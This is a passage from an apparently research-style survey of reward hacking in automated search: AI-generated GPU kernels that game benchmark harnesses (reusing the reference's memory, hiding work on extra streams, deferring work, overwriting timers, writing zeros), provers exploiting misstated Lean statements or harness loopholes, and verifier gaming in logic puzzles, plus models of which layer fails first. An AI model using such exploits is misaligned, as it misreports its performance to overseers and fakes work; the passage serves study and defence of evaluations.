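4. It starts a timer, runs the candidate again and stops the timer. It times the reference in the same way.
5. It divides the reference's time by the candidate's. This ratio is the speed-up, which serves as the score or the reward.

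*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of six published harnesses. Each version compares outputs on five sampled sets of inputs, with a tolerance between 0.00001 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, a routine that returns only zeros passes whenever every number in the correct answer is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models translate PyTorch code into GPU routines and then keep varying the fastest ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times. The team also released about 30,000 of the routines, so outsiders could inspect them.

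*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the system's CUDA kernels with exposing the problem. Sakana AI had issued a correction by 24 February.

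Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common exploit of a harness flaw. The reference runs first and writes the right answer into the GPU's memory. The candidate then does nothing. The harness reads the candidate's output from the same region of memory, finds the reference's answer there and passes the candidate. More test inputs or a tighter tolerance would not have helped, because the reference leaves a new correct answer there on every run.

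Sakana AI's researchers later repeated the exercise with a new system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times once they excluded tasks with exploitable faults. Some routines had reached fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

The original archive also did poorly under review. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used a language model to check Sakana AI's routines for 59 KernelBench problems, starting with the fastest for each problem and stopping at the first acceptable one. The model checked 450 routines and accepted 52, which had an average speed-up of 1.13. Some of the rejected routines were correct but only called existing PyTorch functions, so the number of rejections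 overstates the amount of cheating.

### CUDA-L1 and the second queue

CUDA-L1 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with the speed-up of its GPU code as the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *CUDA-L1* that the model exploited a flaw in KernelBench's timer during early training runs. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and the timer measured the time between a start marker and an end marker on the main stream. The model learned to create extra streams and put the computation there. The end marker no longer had to wait for the computation, so the timer stopped early.

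Of the 250 routines the model produced, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole, and the average measured speed-up was 18x. The team concluded that prompt instructions would not be enough and changed the harness so that the end marker waits for every stream. With this and other repairs, the final model's average speed-up was 3.12x and the median was 1.42x.

Training also turned up other tricks:

- **Deferred work.** The routine returned an object that only promised a result. The timer stopped, and the real computation happened later, when the harness compared the outputs. Users on GitHub spotted this one.
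- **Smaller tasks.** The generated code reduced the batch size or another dimension, so there was less to compute. This resembles a Lean submission that redefines the natural numbers.
- **Stored results.** The routine saved each output under the memory address of its input. When a new input arrived at the same address, it returned the old output. This should have failed the comparison, but a few of the old outputs were close enough to the new ones to fall within the tolerance.

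Deferring work and shrinking the task both exploited flaws in the harness, which mistimed a correct answer in the first case and let the submission alter the task in the second. Returning stored results relied on a loose tolerance as well as a harness flaw, and the tolerance is part of the specification.

Li, Song and colleagues later audited 241 of CUDA-L1's released routines and found no tampering with the timer. The repair may well have worked, but their audit is weak evidence for that because it failed to detect a routine with a hidden stream that they had planted as a test.

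### Tasks that ask for the wrong thing

KernelBench has its own counterpart to the miniF2F problem whose fourth root rounded to 1. Problem 80 of its second level multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean and applies a function called GELU. After the maximum, each row has shrunk to a single number $m$. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the rest of the calculation is

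$$\mathrm{GELU}(m - m) = \mathrm{GELU}(0) = 0.$$

The correct output is therefore zero for every input, so a routine can skip the matrix multiplication and write zeros. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports that language models frequently did this, and excludes the problem for that reason. CUDA-L1's released routine for the same problem stores a zero output and returns it, and Li, Song and colleagues observed no GPU work when they ran it.

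Such a routine gives the specified output for every input, so the fault is in the specification. Whoever wrote the problem wanted a fast matrix multiplication. Other tasks had similar faults. Some took the mean of a softmax, which turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean is always $1/n$. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 tasks from KernelBench for such reasons. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since repaired many of the tasks and replaced a few.

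A more debatable case is a routine that calls an existing library for the main computation. The output is right and the measured time may be accurate, but the system has not written a new routine for that computation. Li, Song and colleagues found this in 229 of the 470 routines they audited from CUDA-L1 and the AI CUDA Engineer. Only 60 of the 470 gave wrong outputs under their more demanding tests. However, the ban on library calls was their own rule, which the original prompts did not impose in every case. Their audit cleared only about 63% of the routines that human reviewers, who allowed declared library calls, considered clean.

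When a team requires new code, models learn to fake it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes routines that call the standard library and pass the result through a custom routine that only copies it. Others add zeros or multiply by ones.

### Counts from the 2026 audits

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives a breakdown by type of exploit. Its automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total:

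| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision and converting the result back | 259 | Specification |
| Overwriting the functions that measure time | 134 | Harness |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | Harness |
| Saving outputs during the correctness check and replaying them under the timer | 67 | Harness |

Lower precision counts as a specification flaw here because the tolerance allowed less exact answers than the designers wanted. By that classification, 301 of these rejections involved harness flaws and 259 involved specification flaws, so neither layer clearly comes first. The benchmark's checks caught all of these submissions, so the counts measure attempts, and a subtler exploit could have escaped the checks.

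The exploits look quite different where the timer is harder to fool. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* used a profiler to measure how long the GPU itself spent on each routine. The reviewing model flagged constant outputs, skipped steps, partial computations and formulas fitted to the test inputs, and none of its categories was a timing trick. Each setup of GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, received 104 to 139 flags for constant or hard-coded outputs, while weaker models rarely tried them. Without any filtering, one setup's average speed-up would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it in later attempts at the same problem.

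The same researchers tried telling GPT-5-mini not to cheat. In one setup the number of flagged attempts fell from 9 to 1, but in another it rose from 50 to 95.

Better tests and baselines seem to help more. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) required routines to beat a stronger baseline and pass hidden tests on four kinds of random input. Two language models then reviewed the 453 winning routines that remained, which led to six confirmed hacks (1.3%). That is a large improvement on a third of all routines, although the models and tasks differ and the reviewers may have missed some hacks.

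The processor's maximum speed provides a further check that doesn't depend on anticipating the trick. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends treating any faster result as an error. A routine that cheats but takes longer than this minimum will still pass.

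### What would leak if proof replaced the tests?

Some optimizers already use proof. A superoptimizer searches for the fastest program that does the same thing as a given piece of code. It typically discards most candidates with quick tests and checks the rest with a solver, a program that settles logical questions. The solver searches for an input on which the two programs differ, and if it proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent.

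Suppose the code halves a whole number and rounds toward zero. Shifting the binary digits one place to the right is faster and passes every test on positive numbers. A solver would find the counterexample −1, for which the division gives 0 and the shift gives −1. If the programmer has specified that the number is never negative, the solver accepts the shift. If that assumption is wrong, the error is in the specification, and the solver has still worked correctly.

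Applied to GPU routines, a proof of equivalence would stop some of the exploits and leave others untouched:

| Exploit | Step it gets through | Would a proof stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the reference's answer in memory | Comparison | Yes |
| Errors on untested inputs | Comparison | Yes |
| Replaying a stored output | Timing | Yes, if the proof covers repeated calls |
| Lower precision | Comparison | Only if the specification rules it out |
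| Writing zeros for problem 80 | Comparison | No, because zero is the specified answer |
| Calling a library | Comparison | No |
| Hidden stream, deferred work or altered timer | Timing | No |

A proof that the output is correct doesn't establish how long the computation took, so a search can still exploit the timer. The proof also doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

Precision is a harder problem. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(1 + 10^{16}) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while $1 + (10^{16} - 10^{16})$ gives 1. A specification that requires identical digits would forbid many legitimate optimizations that reorder sums. One that treats the values as exact real numbers permits the reordering but ignores rounding errors, which can be large. Somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable, and a search can exploit a bad decision even when the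 solver is perfect.

The audits of GPU routines cannot show whether a search has ever exploited an error in its solver. None of the six harnesses in *KernelAudit* uses a solver. Li, Song and colleagues note that existing formal tools for GPU routines check for conflicts between parallel threads or prove equivalence, and are not used as reward checks. Solvers do have soundness bugs, so a search could in principle exploit one.

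### A correct check of the wrong thing

Logic puzzles allow a fairer comparison, because there the check can be exact. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. In a simple case the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound one has a blue car:

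```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
eastbound(train0).
```

The first line is a proper rule, which makes any train with a red car eastbound. The second states only that train 0 is eastbound. Both classify the given trains correctly, which is all the ordinary verifier tests. It tests this property without tolerance or random sampling, but the specification is flawed because the property is weaker than what the task asks for.

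Helff and colleagues detected it by renaming the trains and cars and checking each answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the ordinary check, and GPT-5-nano gave 368. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Most of the shortcuts came on harder puzzles. Some were lists written to look like rules, with particular cars named inside them.

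Older models such as GPT-4o gave no such answers. Helff and colleagues link the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, although they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model trained this way, also gave none. Olmo 3.1, the successor to one of them, had more of the same training and gave 13.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that renames things. With the ordinary verifier, the reward kept rising after around step 250 while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, there was almost no difference. Since the runs differed only in the verifier, the gap in the specification caused the shortcuts, at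 least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

If a model had exploited a soundness bug in the checker that did not depend on names, its answer would have passed both checks and counted as a real solution. The experiment therefore shows that search readily finds this specification flaw, but it does not measure how often search finds flaws in the checker.

Not every model learns to exploit a flawed check. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35%. Without that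 request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the loopholes but differed in how readily they looked for them unasked.

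## How much attack surface does each layer offer?

In the cases so far, solution search has exploited specifications and harnesses but never a proof kernel. The simplest explanation is that they have more places where something can be wrong. A system's attack surface is the set of parts an attacker can reach. How likely a layer is to have an exploitable flaw depends on how much code or text it contains, how new it is, how many people have examined it and how much of it an ordinary submission can reach.

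### Many statements, one proof kernel

Lean's developers maintain one proof kernel, and every Lean user runs it. A team that trains or tests a model usually writes its own harness, which is newer and has had fewer users. Specifications are newer still, because almost every problem needs its own, and often only the author reads it closely. Adams complained in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that even after the first three formalizations of major mathematical proofs, mathematicians had no accepted process for checking such work, and few seemed worried about it.

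Suppose each statement has a chance $p$ of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $N$ statements is faulty is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Yang and colleagues scored 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F items as misaligned with the informal problem. With $p = 0.152$ and $N = 20$, the formula gives $1 - 0.848^{20} \approx 0.96$, so a set of 20 problems would have a 96% chance of containing at least one misaligned statement and would contain about three on average.

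The chance of an exploitable statement is lower, because $p$ measures misalignment and not every misaligned statement is easier than the original. Tsoukalas's count for PutnamBench, 2 of 49 solved problems, is a closer estimate of the exploitable share. At that rate, the chance of at least one exploitable problem among 20 solved ones is about 57%. Errors also cluster, because someone who forgets that Lean rounds 1/4 down to 0 will probably forget it more than once. Clustering leaves more batches with no faulty statement, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk.

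The number of bugs in the proof kernel doesn't grow with the number of problems, because every problem goes through the same code. A larger batch is more likely to trigger an existing bug, but it doesn't create new ones. Harnesses fall in between, since a new project usually means a new script, and one mistake in the script affects every problem it grades.

### The size and record of proof kernels

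Designers of proof assistants try to keep the proof kernel small enough for people to examine all of it. HOL Light, which uses a simpler logic than Lean, is an extreme case. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), its kernel is about 400 lines long, and researchers have verified those lines with HOL Light itself. They had to add an axiom, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

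The figures for Lean are rougher. Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked other Lean users how many lines they have to trust. Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for the official proof kernel and warned that its boundary with the rest of Lean isn't sharp. He put the independent checkers nanoda and lean4lean at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including extras such as a pretty-printer.

Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a larger checker. In *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, Sozeau (2021) puts it at around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus around 10,000 lines of C for a virtual machine that evaluates expressions quickly.

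| Checker | Approximate lines of code | Record |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's proof kernel | 400 | Formally verified |
| nanoda and lean4lean | 6,000 to 8,000 each | At least one soundness bug each |
| Lean's proof kernel | 20,000 | None reported in Lean 3, several in Lean 4 |
| Rocq's proof kernel | 30,000 | At least one proof of `False` a year |

The yearly rate for Rocq also comes from Sozeau. He attributes these proofs of `False` to programming errors and unexpected interactions between features, and considers the underlying logic well tested. Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, a copy of the Rocq developers' list, has 6 unfixed and 49 fixed entries over roughly two decades up to version 8.20, a higher rate of between two and three a year. Some entries are not soundness bugs in the narrow sense. For instance, two of the unfixed ones concern a command that fails to report unsafe settings, much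 like the faulty `#print axioms` in Lean.

Lean's history shows that adding code to a proof kernel can add soundness bugs. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, including arithmetic on very large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types, and these features introduced some soundness bugs.

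Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that it too has had soundness bugs, but he has long thought them a minor danger compared with bad specifications. In a 2012 email exchange that Schmalz (2012) started, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. This is one expert's recollection, and he has a stake in the matter, but it predates DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by more than a decade. If he is right, bad specifications were already causing more trouble than soundness bugs before anyone trained a model against a proof assistant.

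These historical rates may no longer hold. Several soundness bugs in Lean came to light in the summer of 2026, some with the help of AI. In late August, Red Hat opened tickets for two Rocq flaws already in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) concerns the checking of universe levels, and *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) concerns recursive functions.

A proof checker can be heavily used even though few people have read its code. In the forum discussion *Coq trusted kernel code size*, someone who reviews Rocq's proof kernel says that only a few people regularly do so, and calls one part of the system "fuzzy" and another "outright broken". Bugs that everyday proofs don't trigger can remain until someone looks for them.

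### What an ordinary proof can reach

In normal use, a proof term reaches Lean's proof kernel only after the elaborator has built and checked it. The elaborator rejects many malformed terms, so a missing check in the kernel often makes no difference.

For example, one of the soundness bugs from July 2026 involved nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested type, the proof kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared during this step and the proof kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed term there and derive `False`. But the elaborator does check that parameter, so the only way to reach the bug was to write a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the proof kernel. This explanation comes from the Lean developers' account, which skybrian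 quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A prover that writes ordinary tactics would therefore never have triggered this bug, however many proofs it tried. If the harness allows metaprograms, the prover can reach much more of the proof kernel. According to Lean's release notes, Comparator does not block this route, because it passes the malformed term on to the proof kernel.

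Other bugs are out of reach because they need absurd inputs. Carneiro found one while trying to prove that lean4lean's code was correct. Lean stores a number with each expression to record whether it contains certain variables. In an expression nested deeply enough, the number overflowed. Lean detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro could use a variant of this mistake to derive that two different universes are equal. No sensible proof contains an expression nested that deeply, and a prover would have no reason to write one without prior information about the overflow.

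The Rocq developers keep a list of bugs and rate how likely each one is to matter in practice. Many ratings in Debian's copy of the list are low because an exploit needs a plugin or a hand-made compiled file, and they call one old bug "unprobable by chance". A few bugs were easier to hit. Enrico Tassi found one in 2014 by running Rocq's separate checker on a large mathematics library, and the developers thought people could exploit it by mistake.

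*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) argues that a soundness bug in Rocq is highly unlikely to cause a wrong compilation by accident in CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof depends on Rocq. CompCert's developers would have to trigger the bug without noticing, the resulting proof would have to look innocent to anyone who inspected it, and the faulty optimization would have to apply so rarely that tests missed it. This argument assumes that nobody is trying to cheat, which is a safer assumption about compiler developers than about a system that earns a reward for every accepted proof.

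Specifications have no such protective layer. Everyone who tried to prove `mathd_algebra_275` was given the contradictory hypothesis, though some provers failed to use it. Much of a typical GPU harness is also exposed, because the submitted routine runs alongside the code that times it.

Users can enlarge the checker's attack surface by choosing to trust more code, as they do when they permit `native_decide`. The string bug that Trail of Bits exploited through `native_decide` affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Carneiro calls the underlying feature "unsound by design". Compiled Lean code can call functions written in C, and a programmer can give a function a separate implementation that need not match its logical definition.

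### Checkers with a larger surface

If attack surface explains the ordering, soundness bugs should turn up much sooner in checkers that are larger and easier to reach. We can test this on SMT solvers such as Z3, which decide whether any values satisfy a given formula about numbers, strings or other data. To prove a claim, a user asks the solver for a counterexample, and the answer "unsat" means that none exists. These solvers do far more than a proof kernel, because they search for the answer themselves, using specialized procedures for each kind of data. A user's formula goes straight into those procedures.

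*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) gives totals for the soundness bugs reported in two SMT solvers before anyone tested them on a large scale. Z3 had fewer than 150 between April 2015 and October 2019, at most about 33 a year. CVC4 had fewer than 50 between July 2010 and October 2019, at most about 5 a year. Nearly all the known soundness bugs in SMT solvers had been found through programs that used the solvers for other purposes. Ordinary use therefore revealed soundness bugs in Z3 perhaps ten times as often as people reported them in Rocq, which fits the argument from attack surface well. CVC4 is weaker evidence, since its rate may have been only about twice Rocq's.

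Winterer and colleagues then went looking for more by fuzzing, that is, by feeding the solvers large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Their tool, OpFuzz, has only 212 lines of code. It takes an existing formula, swaps one operator for another that fits in the same place, and gives the result to both solvers. If one answers "sat" and the other "unsat", one of them is wrong. Two such swaps produced the formula

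$$\frac{2a}{a} = \frac{a}{a} = 1.$$

This has a solution. The left side is 2 for every nonzero $a$, but the standard that SMT solvers follow lets division by zero take any value, so $a = 0$ works if $0/0$ is 1. Z3 wrongly returned "unsat", so anyone using it to prove that no such $a$ exists would have received a false proof.

In one year, OpFuzz found 819 confirmed bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs (157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4). Not all of these could produce a false proof, because the studies also count a wrong "sat" as a soundness bug, and a wrong "sat" is only a false alarm for someone trying to prove a claim.

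Later tools kept finding bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had language models read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate test formulas. The tests found 43 confirmed bugs of all kinds in Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. They say newly added features are a source of bugs that older tests had neglected. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 18 confirmed bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5 from a six-month campaign. At least one was a soundness bug, in which Z3 wrongly answered "sat" to a formula that mixed whole-number arithmetic with cosines.

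So soundness bugs do appear sooner in checkers with more attack surface, but this doesn't show that they appear before specification flaws. Nobody counted how often, over the same years, Z3's users gave it a query that didn't express what they meant to check, and fuzzing, though also a search for flaws, couldn't have found those mistakes.

Floating-point arithmetic gives a checker more ways to be wrong without necessarily adding much code. Neural-network verifiers try to prove, for example, that no small change to an image can alter the label a network gives it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) explains that these verifiers typically model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but in practice both the network and the verifier round their results.

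Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit the difference by detecting features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic. The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the result, so a network could switch from good to bad behavior depending on the result of a test sum. Every verifier Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable.

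Many of these apparent cases of checkers failing early may be failures of the specification. Szász and colleagues distinguish a verifier that gives correct bounds for the exact, unrounded network from one that gives correct bounds for the network people actually run. If a verifier of the first kind is right about the exact network but the deployed one misbehaves, the specification describes the wrong network and the checker has made no error. If rounding inside the verifier produces a wrong answer about the network it was asked to check, that is a soundness bug. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* reports such a bug in a verifier called CROWN, provided that the attacker can change the network's structure or weights. Researchers designed all these attacks, so they don't show that ordinary training would tend to produce the same errors.

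### Is size a good measure?

Lines of code are arguably a poor measure of how many exploitable errors a program contains. Going by size alone, we would expect search to find flaws in the checker before flaws in the specification, because a school exercise takes a few lines of Lean to state, while Rocq's proof kernel is about 30,000 lines.

Errors are more densely packed in formal statements than in the proof kernel. If a statement takes five lines, a misalignment rate of 15.2% comes to about 30 faulty statements per thousand lines. Rocq's list has 55 entries for roughly 30,000 lines, which is fewer than two per thousand after two decades of finding bugs. The comparison is crude because many misalignments are harmless, a statement also relies on library definitions that take up more lines, and the kernel surely has bugs that nobody has found. Still, size alone cannot explain why search finds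 misformalizations first. Most of the explanation must be that the statements are new, few people read them, and every submission has to deal with them.

Size is also a poor guide for comparing checkers with each other. OpFuzz found almost six times as many soundness bugs in Z3 as in CVC4, though both were mature solvers doing the same job. nanoda is much smaller than Lean's proof kernel, but until July 2026 it failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression. lean4lean is also small, but it shared the bug in nested types because Carneiro had ported that part from the official proof kernel. Operating systems with a deliberately small core, called a microkernel, are a similar case. Heiser (2026) credits that design with a dramatic reduction in attack surface, yet several commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

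A few parts of a proof kernel account for a large share of its bugs. In Debian's copy of the Rocq list, 19 of the 49 fixed entries concern the machinery for evaluating expressions quickly. One of these bugs confused constructors (the basic ways of building a value) in types with more than 256 of them. Another mistranslated names into OCaml, which made Rocq treat True and False as the same thing. Removing 1,000 lines of that machinery would probably improve soundness more than removing 1,000 lines elsewhere in the kernel.

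The age of a checker may therefore be a better warning sign than its length. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a custom checker, 9,921 lines long, that confirms that automatic changes to a program preserve its behaviour. It is longer than nanoda and about a third as long as Rocq's proof kernel. Each new family of changes adds another list of conditions that the checker has to get right. The developers proved a reference version correct in Lean and tested their Python checker against it, which should catch many errors. But the Python code has had far less use than Rocq, which has been used for decades, so a search that optimizes against it could well find a soundness bug much sooner than one that optimizes against Rocq.

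## How much search does it take to reach each kind of flaw?

Attack surface limits which flaws a search can reach, but a flaw within reach may still take a billion attempts to hit. Consider the simplest kind of search, one that learns nothing from its failures. It draws proofs or programs from a fixed distribution, such as the outputs of one model given one prompt, until the check accepts one. Let $q$ be the chance that a single attempt exploits a given kind of flaw. If attempts are independent, the search needs $1/q$ of them on average, and the chance of at least one exploit in $n$ attempts is

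$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, a search takes 10,000 attempts on average to hit the flaw and has a 63% chance of hitting it within that many. Many real provers also learn from reward, which this calculation leaves out in order to isolate how hard each kind of flaw is to hit in the first place.

### Why a misstated goal needs no discovery

A prover exploits a misstated goal by proving it as written with its usual tactics. It doesn't have to detect that the statement differs from the original problem. In the discussion that Rute started, Zhu noted that `norm_num at h` is enough to prove `mathd_algebra_275`, the miniF2F problem whose fourth root rounds to 1. That command simplifies the numbers in the hypothesis `h`, and provers use it all the time.

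Questions are especially easy to misstate. "Is there a whole number with property P?" doesn't say which answer is right, so a careless translation asks for a proof that there either is one or isn't:

```lean
theorem target : (∃ n : ℤ, P n) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, P n) :=
  Classical.em _
```

`Classical.em` is the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement is either true or false. The proof works for any P and does not answer the question. *Sage* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, reports that provers frequently exploit statements like this one. If the task is instead to describe all the objects with property P, a prover can answer "the set of objects with property P", which is correct by definition.

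A mistake in a definition can have the same effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a large collection of research problems in Lean, gives the example of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first version of the definition also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Those are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified and any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true.

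Other mistakes make a statement false, and then a search for a valid proof never succeeds. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) gave two provers 20 benchmark problems that were unprovable as stated, and neither solved any. After corrections, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. The failures before correction are also a small test of the harness and the checker, because a pass on an unprovable statement would have required a flaw in one of them. The same small DeepSeek model had used the `apply?` trick on Putnam problems, although a newer version of Lean would have blocked it.

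*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in a project on the theory of machine learning. The AI agent kept leaving `sorry` in its proofs and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The agent had repeatedly reviewed the statements without spotting the mistakes, and it didn't get past the check either.

The value of $q$ for specification flaws therefore depends on how many statements have a usable shortcut. In an audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. At most two had a trivial shortcut. If a prover took such a shortcut half the time, about 1% of attempts at randomly chosen statements would exploit one.

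### One command or several unusual steps

Exploiting a harness flaw may also take only one familiar command. Benchmarks often state each problem as a theorem with `sorry` as its proof. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, Lean then treats the theorem as available, so a prover can "prove" the problem by citing it. Citing an earlier theorem is one of the most common things a prover does, and a script that looks for `sorry` only in the submitted text would miss this. The `apply?` trick was somewhat harder to reach because it also needed an undeclared universe level.

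Exploiting a soundness bug usually takes several steps. If $p_i$ is the chance of getting step $i$ right after all the earlier ones, then

$$q = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k.$$

If an exploit takes four steps and each has a 1 in 200 chance, $q$ is 1 in 1.6 billion. Exploiting the 2026 bug in Lean's nested types took roughly four steps: an unused parameter, a malformed term in its place, a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator, and a derivation of `False` from the result. Leaving out any of them produces an error or a harmless definition.

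Provers can find honest proofs with hundreds of steps because each step is fairly likely given the goal, and Lean reports which goals remain, so a prover can tell whether it is making progress. For AlphaProof Nexus, Tsoukalas and colleagues also had a language model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, because Lean's own verdict is only pass or fail. The search then built on the better ones. An unfinished soundness exploit would probably score badly on plausibility, so this kind of guidance helps honest proofs much more than it helps exploits.

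The Rocq developers' risk ratings also suggest a tiny $q$ in ordinary use. One universe-level bug was in the code from May 2006 to October 2011. The developers rated it "unlikely to be activated by chance" in Coq's *critical-bugs*, an older edition of their list. These ratings are judgments, not measured frequencies.

### A race between the layers

Suppose a search makes $r$ attempts an hour. It then finds flaws of kind $i$ at a rate of $\lambda_i = r q_i$ per hour. If the flaws are independent and the rates constant, the chance of having found nothing by time $t$ is $e^{-\Lambda t}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of all the rates. The chance that kind $i$ comes first is again its share of the total:

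$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\Lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\Lambda}.$$

The speed $r$ cancels out. A search that runs a thousand times faster reaches every flaw a thousand times sooner, but in the same order.

The following values are invented, since nobody has measured all three for the same prover:

| Layer | $q$ | Average attempts needed | Cost at one cent per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $10^{-2}$ | 100 | $1 |
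| Harness | $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | $100 |
| Checker | $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | $10 million |

With these values, a specification flaw comes first in 99% of searches and a harness flaw in nearly all the rest. The checker comes first with probability

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-2} + 10^{-4} + 10^{-9}} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

Changing the values moves this result by very different amounts:

| Change | Chance that the checker comes first |
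|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| Soundness bugs 1,000 times easier to hit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harness flaws 100 times easier to hit | 1 in 20 million |
| No harness flaws | 1 in 10 million |
| No specification flaws | 1 in 100,000 |
| No specification flaws, and harness flaws at $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 11 |

Repairing the harness alone makes almost no difference, because search already finds a specification flaw first in nearly every case. Search is reasonably likely to find a checker flaw first only when both the specification and the harness have been almost completely repaired. The ordering therefore doesn't depend on the exact value of $q$ for the checker. Even if $10^{-9}$ is too low by a factor of 1,000, the checker still comes last by a wide margin as long as the specification is unrepaired.

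### When the chances vary between targets

The weakest assumption is that each $q$ is the same for every target, because a particular statement either has a shortcut or doesn't. Suppose 2% of statements have one that a prover takes in half its attempts, and the rest have none. The average $q$ is still 1%. The simple model then gives a 63% chance of a specification exploit after 100 attempts at one randomly chosen statement, but in this example the chance is about 2%, and further attempts barely raise it.

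Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove a general version of this for ordinary success rates. When the rate varies between problems, the share of problems with at least one success always falls below the curve $1-(1-q)^n$ calculated from the average rate. They found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem, so most of the shortfall comes from differences between problems. The share can also approach its limit very slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of every attempt failing falls exponentially on any single problem, but the average over many problems can follow a power law if enough of them have a tiny $q$. If that average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, 100 times as many attempts reduce it only tenfold.

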